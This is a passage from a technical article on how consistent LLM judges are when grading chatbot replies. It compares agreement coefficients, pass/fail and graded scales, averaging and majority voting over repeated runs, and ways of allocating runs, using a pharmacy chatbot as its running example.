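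### Near-zero agreement in a safety study

A near-zero agreement coefficient can mean that a judge is almost perfectly consistent or that several judges agree about as often as they would by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports both cases. Six judges answered yes/no questions about chatbot responses, such as whether a response was safe and whether it was a refusal. One group of 300 responses covered topics such as financial advice and automated decisions. Each response came in six languages, and the study checked whether a judge gave all six versions the same verdict. This differs from rerunning a judge on identical text, but the statistics work the same way.

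Command-A and Gemma each gave matching refusal verdicts across versions of the same response 99.89% of the time, yet alpha was 0.00. A single "yes" among a judge's 1,800 verdicts would produce these figures. It would disagree with the verdicts on the other five versions of the same response, so 5 of that response's 15 pairs would not match. Averaged over 300 responses, the disagreement would be 0.11%. Two verdicts picked at random from all 1,800 would also disagree 0.11% of the time, so $D_o$ would equal $D_e$ and alpha would be zero. A third judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same verdict every time, so $D_o$ and $D_e$ are both zero and alpha is undefined.

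Vishnubhotla and colleagues treat high overlap with a near-zero coefficient as agreement without meaningful reliability. This is right in that a set with almost no refusals can't show whether a judge recognizes one. But the 99.89% overlap is the relevant figure for whether these verdicts would change in translation.

The low alphas for safety are more worrying. When the six judges rated the same responses, their raw agreement on safety was between 74% and 79%, depending on the language, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other judges by rating most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that it is unsafe for a language model to give such advice. Despite the high raw agreement, one judge's verdict was almost no help in predicting another's.

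The same study included 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. On the English versions, the judges agreed about refusal 95.5% of the time, down from 99.8% for the first group, but alpha was higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.40. This group had many refusals and many other responses, so it was a better test of whether the judges could tell them apart.

### Full scores and binned scores

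Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report agreement between two LLM judges before and after grouping the scores into bins. They studied models that become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' responses from 0 to 10, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the same responses as a check. Alpha was 0.627 for the full scores, and weighted kappa was 0.651 after they grouped the scores into three bins (misaligned, neutral and aligned).

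The agreement figure is 0.024 higher after binning, but part or all of that gap could come from the change of coefficient. Alpha pools the judges' scores, while weighted kappa keeps each judge's own distribution, so differences between the judges' average scores lower kappa slightly less than alpha. GPT-4.1-mini's scores averaged 3.23 and Claude's averaged 4.37.

Claude agreed with itself much more closely than with GPT-4.1-mini. Over three runs at temperature 0, 94% of its scores were identical and the ICC was 0.977. The ICC is this high partly because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of responses with low, middle and high scores.

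Using a cutoff instead of average scores hardly changed the study's main results. Comparing average scores identified harmful effects in 7 of 23 training runs, and comparing the share of responses that scored below 3 identified the same 7. After a correction for testing so many runs, the two methods differed on one run.

### Which statistic answers which question

For repeated runs of one judge, Krippendorff's alpha is usually the most convenient coefficient. Cohen's kappa uses a separate pass rate for each rater, which makes sense for two different judges. But two runs of an unchanged judge should have the same underlying pass rate, so a difference in their observed rates is either noise or a sign that something has changed, and should count as disagreement. Alpha counts it as disagreement by pooling the runs, and it works with any number of runs and with missing results.

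The Pearson correlation between runs is less suitable. If every score dropped by one point in the second run, the correlation would still be 1, even though many replies near the cutoff would now fail.

| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Will an item get the same verdict next time? | Raw agreement between runs |
| Will a failed item fail again? | The share of fails that repeat, reported alongside the share of passes that repeat |
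| Do the verdicts reliably tell items apart? | Alpha, with the pass rate |
| Do the scores reliably tell items apart? | The ICC, or alpha with squared differences |
| Do two different judges agree? | Cohen's kappa, weighted if there are several grades, with each judge's pass rate |
| Will the pass rate be the same next time? | The standard deviation of the pass rate over several runs |

To measure how a cutoff affects reliability, a team should compute the same coefficient on the same items before and after applying the cutoff. Alpha with squared differences works for both scores and verdicts. If a fail counts as 0 and a pass as 1, the squared difference is 1 for a changed verdict and 0 for an unchanged one, so the formula needs no adjustment.

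## Asking the judge for a verdict instead of cutting its score

The pharmacy could skip the score and ask its judge, "Is this reply good enough to send to a customer? Answer pass or fail." This is a different measurement from cutting a score, because the judge now sets the line between pass and fail.

### Where the line comes from

With a score, the verdict depends on the rubric's descriptions of a 6 and a 7 and on the cutoff, and the pharmacy wrote all of them. With the direct question, it depends on what the judge takes "good enough" to mean, which could change from run to run. Suppose the judge's impression of a reply has average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, as before, while its boundary has average $b$ and varies independently with standard deviation $s_b$. The chance of a pass is then

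$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{m-b}{\sqrt{s^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

If a reply is 0.6 points above a fixed boundary and $s$ is 0.6, two runs disagree 27% of the time. If the boundary also varies by 0.6, they disagree 36% of the time. But if a clearer question fixes the boundary and halves the noise in the judge's impression, they disagree 4.4% of the time.

A cut score has this problem too, since the judge still has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. A ten-point rubric has nine such boundaries, and only one of them affects the verdict. The best argument for a pass/fail question is probably that whoever writes the prompt can put all their effort into the one boundary that matters.

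For the ibuprofen reply, the prompt could say: "Pass the reply if it mentions the bleeding risk and sends the customer to a pharmacist or doctor. It doesn't have to name a safer painkiller." A reply that used to pass in 60% of runs should now pass in nearly all of them. But adding the same two sentences to the pharmacy's description of a 7 would probably make the scores steadier too. A team that switches to pass/fail and rewrites its prompt at the same time therefore can't tell which change helped.

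There is some direct evidence that the answer format changes the judgment itself. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. The three sets of scores agreed closely on a test of whether statements were toxic, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.95. On MT-Bench, which has open-ended questions, the average was 0.74, and for Mistral-7B, the smallest judge, it was 0.48. Some of the disagreement is ordinary noise between runs, because the judges ran at temperature 1, but it would still be risky to assume that a judge's direct verdicts will match its scores with a cutoff applied.

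### The case for pass/fail questions

Many people who build evaluations prefer pass/fail questions, and the machine-learning consultant Hamel Husain is one of the best-known. The usual case goes something like this:

1. Writing a pass/fail question forces people to decide what a pass means.
2. Neighboring grades are hard to tell apart, so graders disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4.
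3. A middle grade lets graders avoid difficult decisions.
4. Scales require more items to detect a real difference between two systems.
5. A team that wants to track gradual progress can count passes on several yes/no checks.

Contrary to the claim about sample size, pass/fail verdicts usually require more replies than a scale does. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a new version of the chatbot improves every reply slightly. With a cutoff at the median, detecting the improvement from pass rates takes about 57% more replies than detecting it from average scores. If only 5% of replies fail, it takes about four and a half times as many. A scale could require more replies than pass/fail verdicts if its finer grades were almost pure noise, or if the replies really came in only two kinds.

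The claim that the criterion gets clearer is more plausible, but the improvement comes from the wording, not the number of options. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, and LLM judges decided whether each report met them. Adding a few short examples to the criteria raised agreement with human graders by about 1 to 3 points on a 100-point measure. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points. Even with only two verdicts to choose from, judges using the expanded criteria scored between 0.51 and 0.56, when random guessing would score about 0.5. The rewriting had apparently changed what the criteria meant.

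### Two options can still give unstable verdicts

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested three judges on SummaC, a benchmark where the judge labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with a news article. In one example, the article describes a white humpback whale swimming off Australia, and the summary says someone captured it off the Western Isles. They ran each judge three times with the same prompts and settings.

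| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha between runs | Most that two runs could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 11% |

None reached 0.8, the usual standard for good agreement, although Qwen came very close. The last column follows from the definition of alpha. Two verdicts drawn at random from a pool of passes and fails differ at most half the time, so disagreement between runs can't exceed half of 1 − α. This limit would be lower if one label were much more common than the other.

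Qwen3-32B is less than half the size of the Llama model but newer, and current models may well do better still. Giving a judge only two options does not by itself make its verdicts consistent. Llama chose between only two labels, for a question with a fairly clear meaning, and still gave very different verdicts from one run to the next.

The same judges also rated summaries on four qualities, each from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen were highly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but not on fluency. When the judges had to choose between two conversations or call a tie, their alphas were only 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. The tasks differ too much to isolate the effect of the number of options, but what the judge has to assess seems to matter at least as much. Yorke's comparison also suggests that repeatability depends on more than the number of options, since the label-only judge repeated its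 outcomes much better than the judge that reasoned first, with the same five labels.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn that turning off random sampling makes verdicts repeatable but hurts accuracy. The evidence for the loss of accuracy on SummaC is weak. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run, which is no more than the typical variation between runs.

### Removing the middle grade

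Some of the strongest-looking evidence for pass/fail verdicts comes from studies that compare two grades with three. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, judges marked each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". Agreement with human experts rose from 0.53–0.57 with all three labels to 0.72–0.76 when "partially satisfied" was counted as "not satisfied". Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

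The measure is macro F1. For each label, count the criteria to which both the humans and the judge gave it ($a$), all those to which the humans gave it ($h$) and all those to which the judge gave it ($j$). Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{h+j}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the labels. A judge that guesses at random, using each label as often as the humans do, scores about one half with two labels and one third with three. The two sets of figures therefore start from different baselines.

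Merging labels also raises the measure even if nobody changes a single judgment. Here is a made-up set of 100 criteria:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: satisfied | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Humans: partial | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Humans: not satisfied | 4 | 7 | 19 |

The F1 values are 0.75 for "satisfied", 0.25 for "partial" and 0.64 for "not satisfied", so macro F1 is 0.55. If "partial" counts as "not satisfied", 13 of the disagreements disappear and macro F1 rises to 0.75, almost the same increase as in the real study. As with the radiologists' X-ray grades, Cohen's kappa also rises, from 0.39 to 0.50, while weighted kappa with squared distances falls from 0.59 to 0.50, so by that measure the judge and the humans agreed better with three grades.

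The higher baseline from random guessing with two labels explains only part of the improvement. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the averages are about 0.32 for three labels and 0.46 for two. The judges and the humans had particular trouble agreeing on which criteria were partly satisfied.

These figures don't show how well a yes/no question would have worked, because the judges never answered one. A judge with no middle option has to pass or fail each half-satisfied criterion, and it might pass some that the merging rule fails. The rule was fairly strict, lowering the three systems' scores by 6 to 8 points, though their ranking stayed the same.

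The gain from merging was much smaller in *SLR-Eval*, the benchmark of software specifications. Three judges each graded every criterion three times, choosing from five verdicts, such as "partial or incomplete" and "related but not satisfied". These verdicts were then merged into either three categories or two. Agreement among all nine judgments, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two ratings), was 0.819 with three categories and 0.836 with two. All nine judgments matched on 81.5% of cases with three categories and 85.8% with two.

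Agreement may have been high partly because the prompt already covered the hard cases. Under its rules, partial coverage earned no credit, and the people and models who drafted the criteria had to state which near misses don't count. A single LLM judgment agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). These results support defining the boundary carefully, and suggest that a judge can have more than two options and still give consistent results, as long as the prompt explains how each option will count.

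### How merging grades can reorder judges

In *AgentJudgeBench*, where judges score tool use as 0, 0.5 or 1, between 94% and 97% of the disagreements between judges involved a 0.5. If judges picked the three grades at random and equally often, the figure would be about 67%. The higher figure is consistent with the claim that the middle grade causes disagreement, but also with the simpler explanation that judges who broadly agree rarely differ by more than one step.

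Removing the 0.5 grade affects some judges much more than others. The benchmark compares each judge's score with a reference computed by a program, so a judge loses half a point for giving 0.5 to a correct item. Suppose 80 of 100 items deserve a 1 and the other 20 deserve a 0. Judge A is cautious and gives 50 of the correct items a 1 and the other 30 a 0.5. It gives 18 of the incorrect items a 0 and the other 2 a 0.5. Judge B never uses 0.5, and gives the right score to 72 correct items and 14 incorrect ones.

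| | Three grades | Half marks pass | Half marks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A's match with the reference | 84% | 98% | 70% |
| Judge B's match with the reference | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Judge B is slightly better with three grades, far worse when half marks count as passes, and far better when they count as fails. The choice of merging rule most affects the judge that uses the middle grade most often, for better or worse. A ranking of judges on merged verdicts therefore partly reflects how well each judge's use of 0.5 suits the merging rule. We also cannot predict from this table how Judge A would treat those 32 items if asked for a direct verdict.

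### How long should a scale be?

If fewer grades always meant better agreement, two would be best. Neither of the main tests of scale length for LLM judges tried two.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested scales of 5 to 10 points for *PersistBench*, a benchmark of how chatbots misuse what they remember about a user. Three judges scored 30 samples on each scale. All three gave the same score on 40% of samples with the 5-point scale, 33% with the 7-point scale and 13% with the 10-point scale.

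Exact agreement is harder with more grades, so the spread of the scores relative to the length of the scale is a fairer comparison. It was 0.073 for 5 points, 0.080 for 7, 0.113 for 8 and 0.088 for 10. The 5-point scale is still best, but the differences are smaller and don't follow a steady trend. With 30 samples, the gap in exact agreement between 5 and 7 points is only two samples. The test also compared different judges, so it doesn't show how consistently any one judge would repeat its own scores.

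*PersistBench* then applies a cutoff anyway, counting a score of 3 or more as a failure. Its chosen judge matched the median human score on 56% of a validation set, and the best candidate judges were within one point of it at least 92% of the time. A one-point error changes the verdict only when it moves a score from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 2. A five-point scale with a cutoff can therefore give fairly dependable verdicts even when nearly half the scores are slightly off.

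Li and colleagues compared LLM scores with those of 12 graduate students on 150 items. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The paper recommends the 0–5 scale overall, but 0–100 was best for judging how similar two sentences are, and 0–10 was best for MT-Bench.

The experiment tested the range of the numbers, not how many grades there were, because the raters could use fractions. Someone who gives a 3.7 out of 5 is making as fine a distinction as someone who gives a 74 out of 100. If coarseness were the explanation, 0–100 should have done worst, but it nearly tied for first. The result therefore doesn't support using coarser scales, let alone going all the way down to pass/fail.

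### Yes/no checklists

Supporters of pass/fail questions often suggest using several of them. For example, the judge might check whether the reply contains each of five facts instead of rating its accuracy from 1 to 5. Each question can be precise, and the total still shows gradual progress.

As in HealthBench, the total is a graded score, so everything said about cutoffs applies to it. Suppose the pharmacy has 12 equally weighted checks and passes a reply that meets at least 10. If a reply clearly meets 9, clearly misses 2 and meets the last one in half of all runs, it passes in half of all runs. The reply is as borderline as it was without the checklist, but the pharmacy can now see which check is responsible and rewrite it. That is much harder with a single score that wavers between 6 and 7.

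A checklist can also reduce noise, because errors on different checks partly cancel out. Suppose each of $K$ checks has a chance $p$ of coming back "met", and the correlation between the noise on any two checks is $r$. The standard deviation of the share of checks met is

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\bigl(1+(K-1)r\bigr)}$$

The table shows the result when each check comes back "met" in 90% of runs.

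| Number of checks | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

If the noise is independent, using 48 checks instead of one cuts the standard deviation to about a seventh. It falls by less than half if the noise has a correlation of 0.3 between checks, and no number of extra checks could then bring it below 0.16.

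Correlated noise is likely when the judge answers all the questions at once. In *SLR-Eval*, each judge receives the whole rubric in one prompt and returns all its verdicts together, so misreading a response in one run could change several verdicts. Sending each criterion in a separate request, as the study of Google's AI Overviews did, prevents one run's misreading from spreading to other checks. It requires more calls, though, and doesn't help with mistakes that the model makes every time. If the pharmacy's judge doesn't account for naproxen also raising the risk of bleeding, it could get every check about naproxen wrong in every run. Those errors wouldn't appear as disagreement between runs or cancel out. *SLR-Eval* warns that separate runs can share errors specific to a model.

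Unequal weights reduce the benefit further. In the pharmacy's earlier rubric, mentioning the bleeding risk earned 8 of the 16 available points, so changing that one verdict moves the score by half the scale. Sharma and colleagues weight their criteria from −5 to 5, so a criterion worth 5 counts as much as five criteria worth 1.

Breaking a judgment into parts doesn't always make it more accurate, either. When *AgentJudgeBench* replaced a free-form prompt with one that defined four aspects of tool use, one judge's agreement with the reference rose by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and a weaker model under test, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but fell by 0.8 on hard ones.

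### When a direct question helps

Asking the judge directly for a verdict is most likely to help when the question is already close to yes or no, such as whether a reply mentions the risk of bleeding. This fits the exception Kraemer notes. A direct question can also help with matters of degree if the prompt specifies exactly where the line is, including how to treat near misses.

If the prompt leaves this out, the verdict depends on how the judge interprets the question. In one *AgentJudgeBench* item, a customer asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The correct procedure is to check the time of the purchase, check the amount, and then combine the two results. The model under test checks the amount first. The reference program, which compares the steps position by position, scores the order 0.33 out of 1. The LLM judge gives it full marks, because either check can come first.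 Both scores are reasonable, since a question like "Are the steps in the right order?" leaves open whether the order of the two checks matters. A judge that always answers "yes" would look perfectly repeatable, but readers might never learn that it had used the looser meaning.

The prompt should also tell the judge what to do when in doubt. In *AgentJudgeBench*, judges without a reference answer were instructed to give full marks by default. Raw agreement between them was 92.6%, compared with 79.1% when they had a reference. The paper attributes the higher agreement to this default rather than to real consensus. The default had mostly been hiding the mistakes of the two weakest models under test. Changing it to half marks improved the judges' match with the reference by 4.1 and 5.6 points for those models, but by no more than a point for the others.

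None of these studies asked one judge several times for both scores and direct verdicts on the same items. A team could do this fairly cheaply with its own judge. It would need a score cutoff that gives about the same pass rate as the direct question, since otherwise one method could look steadier just because it passes nearly everything. To find the judge's hidden boundary, the team could also write a series of gradually worse replies, such as the ibuprofen reply with one more piece of advice removed each time, and see where the verdict changes from pass to fail.

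## Repeating the judge, and whether to average before or after the cutoff

The pharmacy could score every reply five times instead of once. It could then average the scores and compare the average with the cutoff, or compare each score with the cutoff and take the majority verdict. Both rules make most verdicts more repeatable, and averaging usually needs fewer runs. But for some replies the two rules give opposite verdicts, however many runs the pharmacy uses.

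### How many runs each rule needs

Suppose again that a reply's scores follow a bell curve with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Let $d = (m-c)/s$ be the reply's distance above the cutoff $c$, measured in standard deviations. The average of $k$ independent runs has a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt{k}$, so the reply passes with probability

$$P_{\text{average}} = \Phi(d\sqrt{k})$$

With voting, each run passes the reply with probability $p = \Phi(d)$. For an odd number of runs, the majority passes it with probability

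$$P_{\text{vote}} = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

A pass is the "right" verdict here only in the sense that it matches the judge's own long-run average, which may itself be wrong.

If a reply averages 6.8, the effective cutoff is 6.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, the reply is half a standard deviation above the cutoff and a single run passes it 69% of the time. With five runs, it passes 86.8% of the time if the scores are averaged before the cutoff is applied, and 82.5% of the time if the verdict is a majority vote.

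Voting does worse because it ignores how far each score is from the cutoff, so a narrow pass counts as much as a 10. For an odd number of runs, majority voting is the same as comparing the median score with the cutoff, and the median of a few normally distributed scores varies more than their average. Close to the cutoff, $p$ is about $\frac{1}{2} + d/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the share of runs that pass has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. The expected share is therefore about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,d\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations above one half, compared with $d\sqrt{k}$ for averaging. To match averaging, voting needs $\pi/2$, or about 1.6, times as many runs.

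The table shows how many runs give the right side at least 95% of the time. For averaging, the number is $(1.645/d)^2$, rounded up.

| Distance from the cutoff, in standard deviations | Runs needed with averaging | Runs needed with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 271 | about 425 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

A reply exactly at the cutoff passes half the time no matter how many times the judge is run. Across a whole set of replies, though, even a few runs help. Averaging $k$ runs divides the rerun disagreement by about $\sqrt{k}$, so five runs would reduce the early chatbot's disagreement from 13.5% to about 6%. Voting would reduce it to about 7%. Out of 200 replies, about 12 would change verdict with averaging and about 15 with voting, down from 27. Halving the disagreement again would take four times as many runs.

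*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) also found diminishing returns from adding runs in its safety scores, which range from 0 to 100. Stability improved fastest between one and five runs, and with ten runs the scores were stable to within about one point.

Comparing the average of whole-number scores with the original cutoff can fail a reply that passes in most runs. If the pharmacy's cutoff is 7, a reply that scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6 passes in four runs out of five, but its average of 6.8 fails. To be equally strict, the average needs the effective cutoff of 6.5. In the Microsoft experiment, the judge gave a 4 in 60% of runs and a 3 in the rest. With a cutoff of 4, the majority of five runs would pass that input 68% of the time, but the average would pass it only if all five scores were 4s, which happens 8% of the time. With a cutoff of 3.5 on the average, the two rules give identical verdicts.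 When a judge uses only two neighboring scores, averaging them uses no more information than counting the passes.

### When the two rules settle on different verdicts

Suppose a reply scores 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and the cutoff is 7. A majority vote passes it. The average is 5, which fails, and would still fail with a cutoff of 6.5. If the judge gives this reply a 7 in 60% of runs and a 2 in 40%, more runs will only make majority voting more likely to pass it and averaging more likely to fail it.

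The right choice depends partly on why two runs gave a 2. If the software misread the judge's output in those runs, taking the majority verdict is better because it ignores the errors. If the judge correctly detected a dangerous dose in those runs and missed it in the other three, averaging the scores gives the better verdict. The pharmacy can find out which happened by reading the judge's reasoning, which would be more useful than another fifty runs.

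The majority vote estimates which verdict the judge would give most often, so it suits a team that wants a steadier version of its existing single-run verdict. The average estimates how highly the judge rates the reply overall. It assumes that a drop from 7 to 2 is five times as bad as a drop from 7 to 6, which the rubric may not support.

For the pharmacy's safety check, sending replies with a very low score to a human would make more sense than failing any reply that fails in at least one run. The second rule gets stricter with more runs. A reply that passes 90% of individual runs would fail 41% of the time with five runs and 65% with ten.

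*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultations, uses the median score from each panel of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't decide the score. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1. The paper argues against using the mean, which would be 0.67 here, because none of the judges gave that score.

An in-between value can be useful, though. Yamauchi and colleagues compared several ways of combining GPT-4o's five scores. The average correlated with human scores at 0.666, compared with 0.648 for the median, 0.647 for the most common score and 0.635 for a single score from greedy decoding. They suggest that an average can reflect a judge's uncertainty between a 4 and a 5, while the other methods return one or the other.

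*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a larger gap when it combined scores from reworded versions of a prompt. On three datasets, the average score correlated with human scores at 0.54 or 0.55, and the most common score at 0.44 to 0.47. Keeping only the items where more than half of the scores agreed raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but this rule leaves out the items hardest to judge. When the study kept those items and used their average scores, the combined method beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

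This evidence favors averaging, but all of it concerns graded scores. None of these comparisons checked the verdicts after applying a cutoff, so the advantage could be smaller for pass/fail results.

Repeated runs also change what a pass rate means. If the pharmacy had 100 replies that each pass in 60% of runs, about 60 would pass in a single run, but about 75 would pass by majority vote over 11 runs. A chatbot with a single-run pass rate of 88% and another with an 11-run majority pass rate of 91% may therefore be equally good.

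### Getting the whole distribution from one call

When a judge answers with a score and no reasoning, a single call can replace many runs, as long as the provider reveals the token probabilities. The average score is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_n n\,P(n)$$

where $P(n)$ is the probability of the token for score $n$. For the ibuprofen reply, the earlier probabilities at temperature 1 give an average of 6.85 and a 60% chance of a pass. An unlimited number of runs would approach the same figures.

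Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, sampled ten scores per response from a range of judges at a temperature of 0.7. Individual scores matched the most common one only about 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the judge. Averages calculated from token probabilities avoid that sampling noise. They also improved the judges' average accuracy at picking the better of two responses by up to 5 percentage points, partly because whole-number scores often tie.

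Girrbach and colleagues also asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as a score. This worked well for choosing between responses but matched graded human ratings less well, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Prometheus, a model trained for grading, didn't follow either type of prompt, so the method needs to be tested on each new judge.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. GPT-4o, scoring responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning, picked the preferred response 84.0% of the time by its most likely score and 88.0% by its average. Rounding the average to a whole number lowered accuracy to 85.2%, which suggests how much accuracy a cutoff might remove. *JudgeMoE*, by Liu, James and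 colleagues (2026), likewise found that using the full distribution usually beats using a single score.

The method is much less informative when the judge reasons before scoring, because the reasoning usually determines the score. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation first, the spread of its score distribution shrank from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Measuring how much the verdict would vary therefore also requires sampling the reasoning several times.

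Leaving out the reasoning may reduce accuracy only slightly. Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a rubric and a reference answer, and found that its average scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.664 when it gave no reasoning and 0.666 when it did. But these are older models, and a team whose judge always reasons doesn't have this option.

### Fifty votes from two judges

Yagubyan measured how many votes a judge needs, using 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. For each task, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two answers 50 times and also scored each answer separately 50 times from 1 to 10, all at temperature 1. Both answers were usually good, which made the comparisons harder than most.

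The flip rate, the share of runs that depart from a question's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. For each judge, 8 of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%. The verdict never changed on 8 questions with one judge and 10 with the other. The highest flip rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% only because the judge could call a tie as well as choose either answer.

Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one in seven verdicts would change in a rerun. The real figure is higher, because the first run can also depart from the majority. The published flip rates for GPT-4o-mini imply that two runs would disagree at least 18% of the time, or more than one time in six.

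Not all of this variation is random noise. The experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that favored the first answer would have changed its verdict even if it always gave the same verdict for the same order.

The shuffling also complicates the temperature comparison. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining changes come from the provider's servers, but if the order was still random, position could explain some of them. The comparison also slightly favors temperature 0 because it had only 10 trials per question, and flip rates tend to be lower with fewer trials. For example, a fair coin has an expected flip rate of 38% over 10 tosses and 44% over 50.

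To find out how many votes are enough, Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 trials and checked how often each sample's majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Questions | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with an average flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with an average flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

The figure of 11 votes is an average across very different questions. It is more than the easy ones need and far too few for the hard ones, as the bell-curve calculation would predict. The reference is the judge's own majority over 50 votes, so a 95% match with it doesn't show that the verdict is correct. On the closest questions, even that majority might change if someone collected another 50 votes.

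The experiment also compared the judges' choices with their scores. The average scores of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the judges often chose a winner. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can make two answers seem different when there is little evidence that they are.

That may be true for some questions, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The judges could call a tie. The noise in a single score was about 0.6 points, so with 50 scores per answer, noise alone would produce an average gap of only about 0.1, which is smaller than the observed gaps. Yagubyan's test found no significant difference overall, but it checked whether one set of answers scored higher across all the questions. If each set was better on some questions, the differences would cancel. The judges may also have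 detected small differences in direct comparisons that didn't show up in their scores, because most scores were already close to the top of the scale.

### Stopping early on clear replies

Because easy questions need so few votes, Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 trials for every comparison and 20 to 50 for the close ones. A team can also decide after every run whether to continue. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes one such rule, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. If the leading verdict has $v_1$ votes and the other has $v_2$, the rule calculates

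$$P(\theta > 0.5), \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\ v_2+1)$$

Here $\theta$ is the leading verdict's true share of all possible runs, and before the first run the rule treats every share as equally likely. With three passes and no fails, the probability that "pass" is the true majority is 94%. With four, it is 97%, so a team that wants 95% can stop. If one run returns a fail, the team needs six passes to reach 95%.

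The rule is less reliable for borderline replies because it has a new chance to stop after every run. A reply that passes exactly half the time has a one in eight chance of getting the same verdict in its first four runs, and the rule would then treat it as clear. *CITE* (2026) offers a stricter test, which limits the chance of certifying the wrong answer as the most common, no matter when the user stops. *BARS* (2026) adds the option of ending without naming a majority, which is sensible for a reply at the cutoff because the alternative is to keep running the judge indefinitely.

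If the pharmacy has a fixed budget, it should spend more of it on replies near the cutoff. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, studied the general problem of sorting noisy options into those above and below a threshold. They compare it to an exam, where the aim is to find everyone who passes, as opposed to a contest, where the aim is to find the best. In a near-optimal plan, the number of runs for each item is proportional to

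$$\frac{1}{(|m-c|+\epsilon)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Ignoring the tolerance, a reply 0.3 points from the cutoff needs 16 times as many runs as one 1.2 points away. The tolerance keeps the number finite for a reply exactly at the cutoff, by accepting either verdict for replies within $\epsilon$ of it. Since nobody knows the true averages in advance, the algorithm estimates them as the scores come in and always reruns the item whose side of the threshold is least certain.

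*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, by Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), instead proposes giving more runs to items whose scores vary more. This method needed about half as many runs as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. It is the better plan for reporting the scores themselves. For pass/fail verdicts it can waste runs, because a reply will pass anyway if its scores only vary between 8 and 10.

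### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

The pharmacy could also ask nine different models once each instead of one model nine times. Different models tend to make mistakes on the same items, so a panel corrects fewer of its members' mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

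Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if the correlation is 0 and as one if it is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches $1/\bar{\rho}$ but never exceeds it.

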